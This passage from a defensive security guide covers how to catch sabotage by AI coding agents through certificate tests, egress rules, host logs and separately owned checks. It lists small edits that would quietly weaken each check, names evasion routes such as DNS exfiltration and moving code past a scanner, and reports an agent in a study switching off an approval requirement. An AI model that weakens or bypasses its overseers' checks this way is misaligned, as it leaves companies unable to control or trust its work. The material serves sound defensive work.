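3. Give the server a good certificate from the test authority, and confirm that a payment goes through.
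4. Replace the certificate with a self-signed one, then with one for the wrong name, then with an expired one, and attempt a payment each time.
5. For each bad certificate, confirm that the client stops with a certificate error and that the server receives no card details.

Without the third step, a client that couldn't reach the server at all would seem to refuse every bad certificate.

The table shows the results for a correct client and two sabotaged ones. The first three tests are ordinary ones that a payment service might already have.

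| Test | Required result | Correct client | `verify=False` | Only the name check disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid card | Receipt | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Declined card | Error message | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Slow server | Client gives up | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Good certificate | Payment accepted | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Self-signed certificate, right name | Refusal | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
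| Trusted authority, wrong name | Refusal | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** |
| Expired certificate, right name | Refusal | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |

A client with `verify=False` passes every ordinary test, so a company that runs only those tests would miss the problem. The test needs more than one bad certificate because a client that ignores names still refuses a self-signed one, as the last column shows.

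Many test suites replace the network with a stand-in that returns prepared replies. These tests never open a TLS connection, so the certificate setting can't affect the result. A test of that setting has to make a real connection, even if only to the same machine.

The same approach works for other protections. A tester can log in without the billing role and try to export the invoices, or start a container in a copy of the production cluster and attempt a blocked system call. To test the error reporter, they can put a fake password in the environment, cause a payment to fail and search the report for the password. These tests run against the configuration actually in effect, so they can catch a protection that disappeared because an agent deleted a line.

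Tests cover only what somebody thought to check. Yang and colleagues found that most of the vulnerable apps they identified verified certificates on some connections, so a test of one connection can pass while another is vulnerable. When an agent adds a connection or function, nobody else has written a test for it yet. Tests also miss most input-triggered backdoors. If an agent disables verification only in production, a test that runs anywhere else will pass.

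### Egress rules

Suppose a company lets its payment service contact only the payment processor, the company's log server and its DNS server. A firewall or the cluster enforces this rule from outside the program, so the program's code can't override it. If the error reporter tries to send secrets to an attacker's server, the connection fails, regardless of whether the leak needs a trigger, how the code disguises the secret or whether anyone reviewed the change. A rule like this in a Codecov customer's build system would have blocked the altered script's upload.

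A program may ignore a connection that the firewall blocked, as Codecov's altered script would have, so someone has to read the firewall's log of refused connections. If a payment service tries to contact an unknown address, that is strong evidence that something is wrong, though the cause may be a new feature whose address nobody added to the list of allowed ones.

Egress rules miss leaks through permitted services, such as postmark-mcp's hidden copies of emails. A rule that permits GitHub normally also permits an attacker's GitHub repository, because encryption hides the destination account from the firewall. An attacker can also hide data in DNS lookups, which the company's DNS server will forward unless someone restricts them.

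Network rules give little protection against a disabled certificate check. A rule that allows only certain IP addresses may block a connection that an impostor has redirected to another server, but it won't stop an impostor who intercepts traffic on the way to the correct server. Network rules also can't replace a missing permission check, although they can limit where an attacker sends stolen data afterwards.

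### Host and network records after deployment

If a harmful change gets past all of these checks, the company has to rely on records of what its machines did. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Tan, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such records reveal. The researchers re-enacted seven attacks based on real incidents, including malicious packages and stolen build-system credentials, on Windows and Linux machines with ordinary background activity. They labelled by hand every record that contained a known trace of the attack, such as an address or package name.

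Only 2,919 of roughly 594,000 records contained traces of the attacks. In one attack through npm packages, 51 of 188,270 records did. Of the 40 log files, 18 contained no traces.

On Windows, most traces were in records of activity on the machine itself, such as programs starting. On Linux, most were in network logs, and the attacker's protocol determined which ones. Unencrypted web requests appeared in the web traffic log. Attacks over HTTPS appeared in the log of encrypted connections, which normally shows who communicated but not what they sent.

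Tan and colleagues also tried to reconstruct each attack from five kinds of event: installation, login, download, outside connection and exfiltration. The choice of record sources mattered more than the number of sources. The best single source revealed fewer than 40% of the expected steps. Combining two complementary sources revealed about 1.6 times as many, which would still leave more than a third of the steps unseen.

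Connecting the steps was harder still. The records were not enough to establish any of the eight links between consecutive steps. Four links were plausible because the events occurred within 40 minutes of each other, but the other four had gaps of about two hours to six days. An investigator might therefore know that a machine had contacted a strange address but be unable to show which package was responsible. The result is partly due to the simple matching rules that Tan and colleagues chose, and a more elaborate method might connect more of the steps.

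Sabotaged infrastructure code could leave even less evidence than these attacks, which all had several stages. A leak to the approved log server or a disabled certificate check may add nothing unusual to the records. Excess permissions are easier to spot once someone uses them. For example, if a reporting service that has only read files starts overwriting payroll files, the storage system's access log can show it.

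### Who controls the checks?

An agent that can edit a check can weaken it, often with a small change that honest developers also make.

| Check | Edit that weakens it |
|---|---|
| Data-flow analysis | List a function that does nothing as one that makes data safe |
| Secret scanner | Add a file to the list of exceptions |
| Plan rules | Exempt one storage area |
| Bad-certificate test | Delete the expired certificate, or count any error as a refusal |
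| Egress rules | Permit one more address |

The checks therefore need a separate owner, a person or team whose approval the agent can't supply or bypass. The setting that requires this approval needs the same protection, because an agent in Transluce's study switched such a requirement off.

The build system must also run the owner's copy of the checks. If it loads the tests from the agent's pull request, the agent's edits take effect before anyone has approved them.

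GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that the owner of a group of projects can set a rule that rejects any attempt to add the settings file, and that GitLab's own AI assistant can read these settings but not change them. The Japanese edition, *Claude Codeの「次回から確認しない」が招くシークレット漏洩を防ぐ方法*, describes a scanning policy that individual projects can't switch off.

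A separate owner doesn't make a weak check stronger. GitLab's rule ignores changes to a settings file already in the project. Its scanning policy matches known token formats, so it would probably miss many of the passwords that Apiiro found. An agent can also bypass a check without changing it, for example by moving code to a folder that the scanner skips.

Separate ownership also takes time, because agents have to ask the owner to update tests whenever a feature changes. A company could let agents edit ordinary tests but allow only the owner to change the scanner's exceptions, the list of permitted addresses, and the tests that check that forbidden requests are refused. The owner would then get fewer requests and could review each one properly.
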